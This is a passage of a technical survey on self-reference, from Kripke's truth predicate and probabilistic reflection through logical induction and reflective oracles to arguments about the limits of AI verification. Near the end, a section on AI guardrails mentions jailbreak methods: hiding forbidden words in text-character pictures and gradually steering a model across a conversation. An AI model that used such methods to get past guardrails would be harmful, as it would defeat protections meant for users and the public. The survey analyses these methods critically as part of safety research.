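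Demski and colleagues prove that this agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself either, provided there are no such coordination problems and several other conditions hold. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must know what decision rule it follows. The agent does not need to know which actions the rule will select, so this result respects the Vingean principle better than the first one. The agent may still modify itself when it is indifferent to doing so.

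The paper describes another of its conditions as too strong. The agent's estimate of how well its future choice will turn out must be at least as high as if it already knew the choice. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A set of undated notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the condition to allow an error of up to ε. The conclusion then weakens by the same amount, to say that no self-modification looks better by more than ε. According to the notes, the error would have to shrink to zero as the agent learns, but they do not show that it does.

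The theorem also assumes that an agent can have expectations about its own expectations. Using probabilities does not guarantee this, because an agent that can describe its own beliefs in arithmetic can form a sentence equivalent to "I give this sentence a probability below one half".

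## Machines that describe their own beliefs: from Kripke's truth predicate of 1975 to 2026

A machine that reports on its own beliefs needs phrases for them, such as "true" or "I give this a probability of 90%". If its language also contains arithmetic, the fixed-point lemma applies to each of these phrases. For "true", the lemma produces the liar sentence, so by Tarski's theorem the machine cannot have a truth predicate that satisfies the T-schema for every sentence of its own language.

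Tarski's hierarchy avoids the contradiction by letting each truth predicate apply only to sentences from lower levels. But a speaker doesn't always know which level a sentence belongs to. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, gives the example of Smith, a candidate for prime minister, who says that he has little confidence in anything the next prime minister says today. If Smith wins, his remark was about itself, though its wording doesn't show this. As Saul Kripke pointed out for truth in 1975, whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on who says what, so we can't ban paradoxical sentences on the basis of their form.

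### Kripke's truth predicate

Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* keeps a single language with a single truth predicate. We add a new symbol Tr(x) to the language of arithmetic and work out its meaning in stages. At each stage we have a list of sentences we have found true and a list of sentences we have found false. A sentence can be on neither list. To reach the next stage, we evaluate every sentence by these rules, which Kripke took from Stephen Kleene, apart from the one for Tr:

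- An equation is true or false according to the values of its two sides.
- Tr(⌜φ⌝) is true if φ is on the "true" list and false if φ is on the "false" list.
- ¬φ is true if φ is false, and false if φ is true.
- φ ∨ ψ is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false.
- ∃xφ(x) is true if φ(n) is true for some number n, and false if φ(n) is false for every n.

If the rules don't settle a sentence, it has no value for now.

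At stage 0 both lists are empty. The rules still settle every sentence that doesn't contain Tr, so at stage 1 the sentence 0 = 0 is on the "true" list and 0 = S0 is on the "false" list. At stage 2, Tr(⌜0 = 0⌝) and ¬Tr(⌜0 = S0⌝) join the "true" list. At stage 3, Tr(⌜Tr(⌜0 = 0⌝)⌝) joins it too, and so on.

No finite stage settles the generalization that every sentence in the series 0 = 0, Tr(⌜0 = 0⌝), Tr(⌜Tr(⌜0 = 0⌝)⌝), … is true. We therefore combine the lists from all the finite stages into a stage ω and apply the rules again, which settles it at the next stage. The stages continue in this way through the infinite ordinals.

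Longer lists can give a value to a sentence that had none, but they never change a value we already have. Every stage that changes the lists therefore adds a sentence to them. There are more infinite stages than sentences, so at some stage the lists stop growing. Kripke calls the result a fixed point.

The lemma's fixed points are sentences, whereas Kripke's fixed point is a pair of lists that the evaluation rules leave unchanged. At Kripke's fixed point, φ and Tr(⌜φ⌝) are both true, both false, or both without a value.

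The lemma still gives a liar sentence L, equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). To evaluate L we need a value for Tr(⌜L⌝), and for that L must already be on one of the lists. Since it starts on neither, it never gets a value. The truth-teller, a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is true, never gets one either. We could put the truth-teller on either list at stage 0 and it would stay there, so there are several fixed points. If we put L on one list, the rules would move it to the other.

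The drawback of the construction is that L ∨ ¬L has no value, although it is a law of ordinary logic. "No sentence is both true and false" has no value either, because its instance for L has none. A machine that asserts only what is on the "true" list therefore cannot assert that no sentence is both true and false, which is a basic fact about its own truth predicate.

The machine also cannot say that L lacks a value. Suppose its language had a predicate Gap(x), true of exactly the sentences without a value and false of all others. The lemma would then give a sentence σ equivalent to

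¬Tr(⌜σ⌝) ∨ Gap(⌜σ⌝).

σ is the sentence "σ is false or σ has no value." If σ has no value, the second part is true, so σ is true. If σ is true, both parts are false, so σ is false. If σ is false, the first part is true, so σ is true. We can say that the liar sentence L has no value only because we are using a richer language than the machine's, and Kripke admitted that in this respect he had not fully escaped Tarski's hierarchy.

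We can restore two-valued logic by making Tr false of every sentence without a value. Then Tr(⌜L⌝) is false, which makes L true. Tr now applies only to true sentences, but it does not apply to L, just as the provability predicate of a sound theory does not apply to G.

### Degrees of truth

We could also give L a value between true and false instead of leaving it without one. In Łukasiewicz logic, truth values are numbers from 0 to 1, and if φ has the value v, ¬φ has the value 1 − v. The liar sentence then has the value ½. According to *Infinitesimally False*, the philosopher Hartry Field called a theory of truth based on this logic the most successful that his survey of such theories had covered so far. He still rejected it, because Greg Restall had proved that a version with quantifiers is ω-inconsistent. *Infinitesimally False* argues that Field rejected it too soon.

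A degree of truth is not a probability. If L has the value ½ in Łukasiewicz logic, then so does the contradiction L ∧ ¬L, but a contradiction always has probability 0. A machine that chooses its actions by expected utility needs probabilities.

### Probabilistic reflection

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász circulated a draft called *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They asked whether a language that cannot contain its own truth predicate can at least contain its own probability function. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes their answer as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

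A function P from sentences to numbers is *coherent* if we can get it by distributing a total weight of 1 over structures and letting P(φ) be the total weight of the structures in which φ is true. For example, G is true in N and false in the non-standard model M of PA + ¬G. If N has weight 0.8 and M has weight 0.2, then P(G) = 0.8, and every theorem of PA has probability 1.

Now add a symbol for P to the language, so that the machine can describe its own probabilities. P(φ) is the number itself, and P(⌜φ⌝) is the expression for it in the machine's language. We would like P to be certain of all the correct descriptions of its values and no others. For all rational numbers a and b, that would mean:

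a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

No coherent P satisfies this. The fixed-point lemma gives a sentence γ equivalent to P(⌜γ⌝) < 1, and a coherent P must give equivalent sentences the same probability.

- If P(γ) < 1, then P is certain that P(⌜γ⌝) < 1. This is equivalent to γ, so P(γ) = 1.
- If P(γ) = 1, then P is certain that P(⌜γ⌝) < 1. By the "if" half of the principle, P(γ) < 1.

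Christiano and colleagues kept only the other half:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

This still rules out serious errors about P. If P(φ) lies outside the interval [a, b], then P assigns probability 0 to the claim that P(φ) lies inside it. So P can locate each of its own values as precisely as we like, but it may be uncertain or even mistaken about the exact number.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* also announces the result and illustrates it with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Let w be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜w⌝) < 0.3.

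- If P(w) < 0.3, then P is certain of this, so P(w) = 1, which is a contradiction.
- If P(w) > 0.3, then P is certain of this too, so P(w) = 0, which is also a contradiction.
- So P(w) = 0.3.

P then assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(⌜w⌝) is strictly between 0.2999 and 0.3001. It assigns probability 0.3 to the claim that P(⌜w⌝) is below 0.3, because that claim is equivalent to w, and 0.7 to its negation. The exact principle would require P to assign probability 1 to that negation, and the contradiction would return.

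The principle doesn't determine the probability of every self-referring sentence. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* discusses probabilistic truth-tellers, such as a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is above one half. Such a sentence can have probability 0 or 1 without violating the principle. Henkin's sentence, the analogue for provability, isn't left open in this way, because Löb's theorem shows that it is provable.

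### Why such a function exists

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* outlines the proof, which uses Shizuo Kakutani's theorem about functions whose values are sets. We start with a consistent theory T in the original language, such as PA.

1. Let A be the set of all coherent functions on the extended language that give every theorem of T probability 1. We can think of each function as a point with one coordinate for every sentence. A is not empty, and it is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in A is also in A. It is also compact, so every sequence in A has a subsequence that converges to a point in A.
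2. For each P in A, let f(P) be the set of functions Q in A that are certain of every correct description a < P(φ) < b of P.
3. f(P) is never empty. Take a structure in which T is true, interpret the new symbol as the function P, and let Q give probability 1 to whatever is true in the result. f(P) is also convex.
4. Suppose P₁, P₂, … converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and that each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ). Then Q is in f(P). If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₙ(φ) for all large n. Qₙ is then certain of this description, and therefore so is Q.
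5. By Kakutani's theorem, these conditions guarantee that some P belongs to f(P). This P is certain of every correct description of itself by an open interval.

The principle says "strictly between" because of step 4. If we included the endpoints, P(φ) could equal b while every Pₙ(φ) was slightly larger, and the functions Qₙ would not have to assign probability 1 to the claim that the value was at most b.

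### Objections to the 2013 result

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the proof as nonconstructive, since it shows that P exists without giving a way to compute it. According to the announcement, nobody had yet shown whether P lets a machine trust its successors.

P cannot be certain of its own reflection principle. If it were, and were also certain of its own coherence, it would be certain of a contradiction. We saw that P(γ) cannot be less than 1, so it equals 1, which means P is certain that P(⌜γ⌝) < 1. The principle would then make P certain that this claim has probability 1. Because the claim is equivalent to γ, P would also be certain that P(⌜γ⌝) = 1.

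*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a related contradiction from the harmless-looking principle that anyone who is certain of φ is certain of being certain of it. If we read □φ as "φ has probability 1", the argument uses Löb's three derivability conditions, which provability satisfies without contradiction. It also assumes that φ and ¬φ never both have probability 1. For provability, the corresponding assumption is that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. The 2013 principle avoids the problem because when P(φ) = 1, it requires P to assign probability 1 only to the claims that P(φ) is above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on.

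A critic replying to the announcement objected that the theorem does not show P to be definable in the original language, so the result might depend on a metalanguage. The critic also called the theorem trivial as stated, because a function with only the values 0 and 1 would satisfy it. Replies traced the second problem to a misprint. The theorem should have covered sentences that contain P, as the proof did. A function with only the values 0 and 1 then fails, because a sentence equivalent to "my probability is below one half" can have neither value. The correction does not define P in the original language, however.

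Another reader doubted that the principle is strong enough to guide decisions. Let g be equivalent to P(⌜g⌝) < 0.1, so that P(g) = 0.1. A machine can take option A, which pays 10 if g is false and 0 if g is true, or option B, which always pays 5. A therefore pays 9 on average. But P can satisfy the principle and still make the machine choose B, because the machine is certain it will choose B and the principle does not constrain what it expects conditional on choosing A. It can therefore believe g would probably be true if it chose A. Someone replying in the same discussion reported similar problems and said that stronger requirements were hard to formulate.

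Campbell-Moore raises a more technical objection, which she credits to Hannes Leitgeb. P assigns probability 1 to the claim that P(⌜γ⌝) is less than 1, and hence to the claim that some number n satisfies P(⌜γ⌝) ≤ 1 − 1/n. But for each particular n, it assigns this inequality probability 0. P therefore violates the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of ∃xφ(x) to be the limit of the probabilities of φ(0), φ(0) ∨ φ(1), and so on. This defect resembles the ω-inconsistency of PA + ¬G.

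### Campbell-Moore's ranges

Campbell-Moore applies Kripke's method to probability. Her construction uses several possible worlds. Each world has its own lists of sentences and a probability distribution over the worlds that the agent considers possible there.

In her example, an urn contains 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. If the ball is blue, the agent gives probability ½ to the blue world and ½ to the red one. At stage 1, "the ball is blue" goes on the "true" list in the blue world. At stage 2, "the probability of blue is ½" becomes true in both the blue and red worlds. At stage 3, the agent is certain that this probability is ½.

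Suppose there are three worlds with probability ⅓ each, and φ is true in one, false in another and without a value in the third. Then "φ has probability at least 0.3" is true and "φ has probability at least 0.7" is false, whatever value φ gets in the third world. "φ has probability at least 0.5" has no value yet. If φ never gets a value in the third world, its probability is a range from ⅓ to ⅔. A liar sentence, which never gets a value in any world, has the range from 0 to 1.

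Campbell-Moore expresses self-knowledge with a truth predicate. If it is *true* that φ has probability at least a, then the agent is certain that φ has probability at least a. This principle is consistent even with exact values, provided the agent in each world is certain which probabilities it assigns there. A version of the Gaifman condition for ranges also holds if the probabilities of the worlds are countably additive. The drawback is that L ∨ ¬L has a lower bound of 0 and L ∧ ¬L has an upper bound of 1, and a range from 0 to 1 doesn't help a machine decide what to do.

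### Which probabilities can a machine have?

In arithmetic, the Gaifman condition is too strong for a machine to satisfy. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that if a coherent probability function gives PA's theorems probability 1 and satisfies the Gaifman condition, it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Arithmetic cannot define such a function, because "x has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

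Without the Gaifman condition, arithmetic can define suitable probabilities. One construction starts with the theorems of PA and goes through all the sentences in order, adding each one unless the theory so far refutes it, in which case it adds the negation. This produces a complete, consistent theory, whose sentences we can give probability 1 and all others probability 0. Averaging several such functions gives probabilities between 0 and 1. These probabilities are *limit computable*, which means a program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, although it may never be able to compute how close a guess is.

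Mercier and colleagues also prove that no program can compute such probabilities to any desired accuracy. If one could, we could use it to go through the sentences one by one, choosing φ or ¬φ each time so that our choices so far have positive joint probability. This would produce a complete, consistent extension of PA whose axioms a program could recognize, which contradicts Gödel's theorem in Rosser's form.

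Tarski's theorem rules out definable probabilities that match truth in N, and Gödel's theorem rules out computable probabilities that respect everything PA proves. Mercier and colleagues regard limit-computable probabilities as useless in practice because such probabilities give no guarantee at any finite time. Logical induction provides guarantees before the limit by comparing the machine's beliefs with those of other programs that run in reasonable time.

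### Logical induction

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction in 2016. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as a way for an agent to assign probabilities to what an unfamiliar program will do before any proof is available. On each day n, the method assigns sentences φ prices Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, as if they were stocks, while a slow process lists more and more theorems.

A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Traders are programs that buy and sell shares in amounts that must depend continuously on the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Only outcomes compatible with the theorems listed so far count as possible. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit the market.

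Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm for finding such prices. Each day it considers more traders, limits how much each can lose, and adds up their trades. It then searches for prices at which the combined trades make almost no profit, however the undecided sentences turn out. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the trades depend continuously on the prices.

A program computes the prices, so arithmetic can describe them without a new symbol. For each day n, the fixed-point lemma gives a sentence χₙ equivalent to Pₙ(⌜χₙ⌝) < 0.3. If the price of χₙ on day n were often 0.2 or lower, χₙ would be true for those n, and a trader could buy each share for at most 0.2 and collect 1. If the price were often 0.4 or higher, χₙ would be false for those n, and a trader could profit by selling. The price of χₙ on day n must approach 0.3 as n grows. Near 0.3, a small change in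 the price decides whether χₙ is true, but a trader whose orders change continuously with the price cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling.

On later days, the program can calculate the price from day n. This settles whether χₙ is true, and the price of χₙ moves to 0 or 1. The 2013 function P does not change over time, so P(w) stays at 0.3.

Logical inductors also satisfy an approximate version of the 2013 reflection principle. If a price on day n lies between two bounds by some margin, the market's probability for that fact approaches 1 as n grows. Its probability that PA has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than, say, 2ⁿ symbols also approaches 1, without a search through all those proofs. The prices of Con(PA) and G, which PA cannot decide, converge to values strictly between 0 and 1.

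Each day's prices are computable, but the theorem of Mercier and colleagues implies that their limits are not. No program can therefore compute, for every sentence, how many days to wait before its price is within 0.01 of its limit. The known algorithm shows that a machine can have well-behaved beliefs about its own beliefs, but it is far too slow for practical use.

### Reflective oracles

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which machines can query about their own behavior. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The machines here can also toss coins, and their queries have the form "Does machine M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle.

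*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "liar" machine that contradicts its oracle. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a machine with access to its own code. This machine queries the oracle about whether its own code outputs 1 with probability greater than ½. It then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either fixed answer is wrong.

A reflective oracle must answer correctly when the probability that a machine outputs 1 is above or below p, but it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. Suppose it answers yes to the liar machine with probability q. The machine then outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, and the machine would never output 1. If it were below ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, and the machine would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory,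 so q = ½. If we change the machine's question from ½ to 0.3, the oracle must answer yes 70% of the time, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3. This is the oracle's counterpart of the sentence w.

For a machine that never gives an output, the oracle must act as if the missing probability were divided between 0 and 1 in a definite way, but the definition doesn't specify the division. It also doesn't specify how to treat a machine that agrees with the oracle's answer about itself. Different reflective oracles can make such a machine output 1 always, never or half the time. Fallenstein notes in an online discussion that the oracle also determines which equilibrium machines reach when they play a game against each other. These are Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, so the machines still defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

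Some reflective oracles are limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends an earlier proof of this to machines with more than two possible outputs. The proof uses partial oracles that answer only the first k questions, to limited precision. A program can check in finite time whether a partial oracle satisfies the conditions so far, so it can discard those that fail and approach a complete reflective oracle in the limit.

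Discarding failures in this way also works for the 2013 probability function, if T is effectively axiomatized. If a candidate for P violates coherence, assigns a theorem of T a probability below 1 or misdescribes one of its own values, a program given close enough approximations to its values will eventually detect the error. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some candidate has none of these errors, so there is a P that is limit-computable and therefore definable in arithmetic. This answers part of the critic's complaint about definability, but P need not assign probability 1 to the statement that this definition describes its own values.

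Reflective oracles also let a predictor be one of the hypotheses it considers. In Solomonoff induction, a predictor combines infinitely many hypotheses about a sequence of bits and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that computing the predictor's forecasts takes more power than the hypotheses have. Giving the hypotheses an ordinary oracle does not help, because the best predictor for the enlarged class then needs a stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the class of hypotheses contains its own best predictor.

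Kusum uses this to solve a prediction problem in which every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no rule that a program could compute. The standard Solomonoff predictor can fail to learn the repetition rule, though a normalized version learns it. With a reflective oracle, the predictor's class of hypotheses includes one that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd ones. Kusum proves that this hypothesis's total advantage over the predictor, on a logarithmic scale, has a bound that depends on the length of its description. Because the two make the same forecasts for the odd bits, any advantage must come from the even bits, so the predictor must learn the rule for them.

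### Choosing what to give up

A richer outer language works well for a program that examines a fixed kind of object, such as proofs in a particular theory, and never has to evaluate its own verdicts. A machine that discusses what people say may have to evaluate its own verdicts, because someone may mention its next answer, so the approach works badly there.

Truth-value gaps suit a machine that can decline to answer. The machine cannot have a complete predicate for "I have no verdict on this," so its designers must handle the unanswered questions from outside. If it has to act anyway, it needs a separate rule for choosing an action.

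Approximate self-knowledge suits a machine that needs a probability for every decision. One participant in the 2013 discussion observed that programmers already avoid relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers. But a rule such as "act if the probability is at least 0.3" relies on one, and someone could build a sentence like w to exploit it. Designers can remove the sudden switch at 0.3 by making the machine's response change gradually near the threshold, as the traders' orders do, or by having the machine choose at random there, as a reflective oracle does.

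## Whether the theorems limit AI: arguments from 1961 to 2026

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that no machine can equal the human mind, because people can see the truth of Gödel sentences that machines cannot prove. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Several papers since 2025 use the same theorems to argue for narrower limits, for example on how reliably anyone can verify an AI system.

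### Lucas and Penrose

Suppose someone tells Lucas that a certain machine has all of his mathematical ability. The machine prints sentences of arithmetic forever, and it prints exactly those that Lucas could in principle establish. We can put his argument in four steps:

1. Some effectively axiomatized theory T has the machine's output as its theorems. If the nth sentence printed is φ, let T have the axiom φ ∧ φ ∧ … ∧ φ, with n copies of φ. To recognize an axiom, a program counts the copies and runs the machine until it has printed n sentences. (The logician William Craig invented this device.)
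2. If T is consistent, it does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so the machine never prints G.
3. Lucas can follow Gödel's proof, so he can see that G is true.
4. Lucas can therefore establish a sentence that the machine does not print, so the machine lacks some of his ability.

The trouble is in step 3. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if T is consistent*. If T contains PA, then T proves Con(T) → G, so the machine prints this conditional too. To go beyond the machine, Lucas has to know that T is consistent.

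Lucas does know that PA is consistent, since its axioms are true in N. But a machine that reasons in ZFC can also prove this, and from it can prove PA's Gödel sentence. T is harder, because its theorems are supposed to be everything Lucas could ever establish. To know that T is consistent, he would have to know that his own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. A core objection to Lucas's argument, according to Panigrahy and Sharan (2026) in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, is that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound. Gottlob Frege, for example, thought his axioms for arithmetic were truths of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

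C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas in 1962 with a sentence along these lines:

Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence.

If Lucas asserts the sentence, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this does not make them better mathematicians than Lucas.

In his 1994 book, Penrose tried to avoid the objection by assuming that he knows he is sound. Suppose he also knows that his reasoning is that of a machine F. He can then conclude that F remains sound when the assumption that he is F is added to it, and so that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But he derived this sentence from the assumption that he is F, so the enlarged system should have proved it. Penrose concludes that he is not F. David Chalmers answered in 1995 that the assumption of known soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the person is a machine. If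 K(x) means "I can establish x", knowing my own soundness gives me reflection for K, and I can presumably establish that I have established something, which gives me necessitation. By Montague's theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic has both.

So Lucas may be a consistent machine that cannot prove its own consistency.

### A program that contradicts its verifier

Panigrahy and Sharan, whose paper first circulated in 2025, do not try to show that people surpass every machine. They consider an AI system A that either solves a problem or answers "don't know", and they define three properties:

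- A is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. If A makes random choices, every answer that it has some chance of giving must be right.
- A group of people *trusts* A if everyone in the group assumes that A is accurate.
- A is *human-level* if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, A has some chance of solving it too.

Their theorem is that an accurate system that someone trusts cannot be human-level.

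The main example is the task of deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it halts on every input. In the simplest case, A always gives an answer and makes no random choices. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write a program D that has access to its own code:

1. Run A on the code of D.
2. If A answers "well-behaved", run forever.
3. Otherwise, halt.

If A answered "well-behaved", D would run forever and the answer would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer, so D halts. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can thus prove that D is well-behaved, even though A never gives that answer. D corresponds to the Gödel sentence, with "A answers that D is well-behaved" in place of "T proves G".

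The full proof also covers systems that may run forever without answering. The input to D is now a program P and a supposed record of A's computation on P. D checks the record. If it is genuine and ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved, D runs P on this same input and returns a different result from P's. Otherwise, D returns 0. Checking a record, like checking a proof, always takes finite time, so this version uses the counterpart of Prf(x, y) instead of Prov(x).

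If A is accurate, D runs only programs that halt, so D always halts. Suppose there were a genuine record in which A called D well-behaved. Given D and this record as input, D would have to return something different from its own result, which is impossible. Panigrahy and Sharan state this last step without assuming that A is accurate, but the step requires that assumption. If A wrongly called D well-behaved, D would keep running itself and return nothing, which is not a contradiction. Their theorem still holds because it assumes that A is accurate.

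The same argument works for properties other than halting. For example, a program can do something harmful exactly when A calls it harmless. If A always answers and does nothing harmful itself, then an accurate A cannot call this program harmless, even though the program is harmless.

The argument also has a version with a time limit. Let E be a program that runs A on the question "Does E fail to halt within N steps?" E halts if the answer is yes and otherwise runs forever. If A answered yes in well under N steps, E would halt in time and the answer would be false. An accurate A with less than about N steps available must therefore answer "don't know". People who trust A have a short proof that E does not halt within N steps. This question is finite, like Parikh's sentence about short proofs, so a long enough computation settles it. Panigrahy and Sharan treat each state of the program as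 a point in a finite graph and ask whether a path leads from the starting state to a halting state.

### What trust contributes

D is easy for people only because they assume that A is accurate. Without this assumption, they can prove only that if A is accurate, then D is well-behaved. A may be able to prove this conditional too. Lucas's argument relies in the same way on assuming consistency.

Under these definitions, A therefore falls short of human level once someone trusts it, even though A itself has not changed. Unless someone assumes that A is accurate, nobody has a proof that D is well-behaved, so D does not show that A falls short. If the trust rests on tests or on a mistaken argument, the "provably correct" solution is no more reliable than those tests or that argument.

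Letting A assume that it is accurate does not help. If A then answers "well-behaved", D runs forever and the assumption is false. A different system, A′, can solve D by assuming that A is accurate, but Panigrahy and Sharan point out that another program, D′, then causes the same problem for A′.

People do better than A on this problem only because D depends on A's answer and not on theirs. We could also write a program that sends its code to a mathematician and waits a year for her reply. If she replies "well-behaved", the program runs forever, and otherwise it halts. If she never makes a false claim, she cannot give that reply. Her colleagues and A can both prove that the program is well-behaved if they assume that she is accurate. By the definition above, this mathematician is not a human-level reasoner either.

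The theorem is correct, but it does not show that people are superior to machines. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing for strict human superiority, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The limit applies when the right answer to a question depends on what the system answers.

### Calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement than perfect accuracy. They call A *calibrated* if, whenever it answers "halts" with some probability p greater than 0, the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of p, and the same holds for "does not halt". A system that always answers "don't know" satisfies both conditions.

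In this version, the calibrated system A always gives an answer. The program that defeats it runs A many times on the program's own code. It then uses a statistical procedure to decide whether A answers "halts" more often than a fair coin lands heads, with at most a 1% chance of error. If the procedure picks "halts" as more frequent, the program runs forever, and if it picks heads, the program halts.

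- If p is greater than ½, the program halts with probability at most 0.01, which is far below p.
- If p is exactly ½, the comparison ends with probability at most 0.1, so the program halts with probability at most 0.1. This is also too far below p.
- If p is between 0 and ½, the program halts with probability at least 0.99, which is far above p.

Therefore, if A is calibrated, it never answers "halts", and the program halts with probability at least 0.99. A reflective oracle can handle the liar machine by answering at random, but this does not help A, because the program can estimate A's probabilities by running it repeatedly.

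Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that A must always answer "don't know", but their proof does not rule out the answer "does not halt". A could give that answer 20% of the time and still be calibrated, since the true probability of not halting is at most 0.01, which is within 0.25 of 0.2. The proof does show that A never answers "halts" about a program that almost certainly halts.

### Chaitin's argument and AI guardrails

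Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, claims that no set of guardrails can block every prompt that breaks a given policy, such as a rule against requests for bomb-making instructions. His proof uses Chaitin's version of incompleteness. The truth that no checker can verify is

every program that outputs x is longer than n,

where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a large number. If a checker could verify such a sentence, a short search program could output x and so make the sentence false, as in Chaitin's proof.

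This sentence concerns the length of the programs that output x, whereas a guardrail only has to establish that x is forbidden. Suppose the policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, and for most of the long ones no checker can prove that they have no short program. A simple search for the word still catches all of them. It therefore does not follow that some prompts evade every policy. In fact, Vassilev's search program goes through the forbidden prompts up to a given length, which it can do only if some program already recognizes them. (He could repair this detail by searching through all prompts.)

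Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept only prompts of limited length. There are finitely many such prompts, so a table could in principle list the right verdict for each. The table would be too large to build, but that is a different problem from incompleteness. The attacks he cites are better evidence for his practical conclusion. Some hide a forbidden word in a picture made of text characters, and others gradually lead a model to a forbidden answer over a conversation. He advises defenders to keep looking for new attacks and updating their rules, which is sensible whether or not the theorem applies.

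Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, builds on Vassilev's paper. Here x records one use of an AI system: the input, the output and the policy. P(x) means that the output complies with the policy, and K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Hasan proves that if T is sound and effectively axiomatized, then for all large enough n, T proves no sentence of the form

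P(x) ∧ K(x) > n.

This is true, but only because T cannot prove K(x) > n; the proof doesn't use the policy. Hasan infers that no verifier can certify all the compliant records above a given complexity, but certifying a record only requires proving P(x). If the policy requires a car to brake whenever an object is within ten meters, even Q can check each record by comparing numbers, however complex the rest of the record is. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which assumes that compliant outputs have such proofs. That assumption seems to contradict his corollary.

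Some policies lead to incompleteness, such as the rule against running programs that ever shut the machine down. The incompleteness comes from the program behavior the policy restricts, not from the complexity of a particular record.

### One checker for every system

Other papers rely on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property.

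Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) relative to a set of tasks, the probability of each task, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as time and memory. Majumdar then uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can correctly decide, for every agent, whether it has AGI, and that an agent therefore cannot certify its own AGI.

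Rice's theorem is about all programs, including those that never halt, but Majumdar's agents must stay within fixed budgets. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, a program could run an agent on all of them and compute its score. Proving undecidability for such agents would need a separate argument.

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a method that works for every agent. A particular agent may be easy to certify. Majumdar claims that plans for self-improvement are ill-posed if they rely on an agent certifying itself or its successor. But an agent that builds a successor has to certify only that successor, and it can choose a design that makes this easy.

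Majumdar adds a proposition in the style of Tarski. He argues that if no program can decide which agents have AGI, then no effectively axiomatized theory has a formula φ(x) that it proves of exactly those agents. Otherwise, he reasons, we could decide the question by searching for proofs of φ(⌜A⌝) and its negation at the same time. But if A does not have AGI, the theory need not prove the negation, so the search may never end. The provability predicate is a counterexample to this reasoning, since PA proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) for exactly the sentences φ that PA proves, yet no program can decide which sentences those are. The argument also does not use Tarski's theorem, because it concerns what a theory proves and not what a language can define.

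In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) combines three theorems. Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether it is safe. Gödel's theorem implies that an effectively axiomatized theory strong enough to describe general programs leaves some true claims about safety unproved. Melo and colleagues proposed in 2025 to build only AI systems that always halt on a finite range of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita responds with the third theorem, which Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 and which states that no program can list all the logical sentences true in every finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no program can certify safety for all possible finite hardware configurations.

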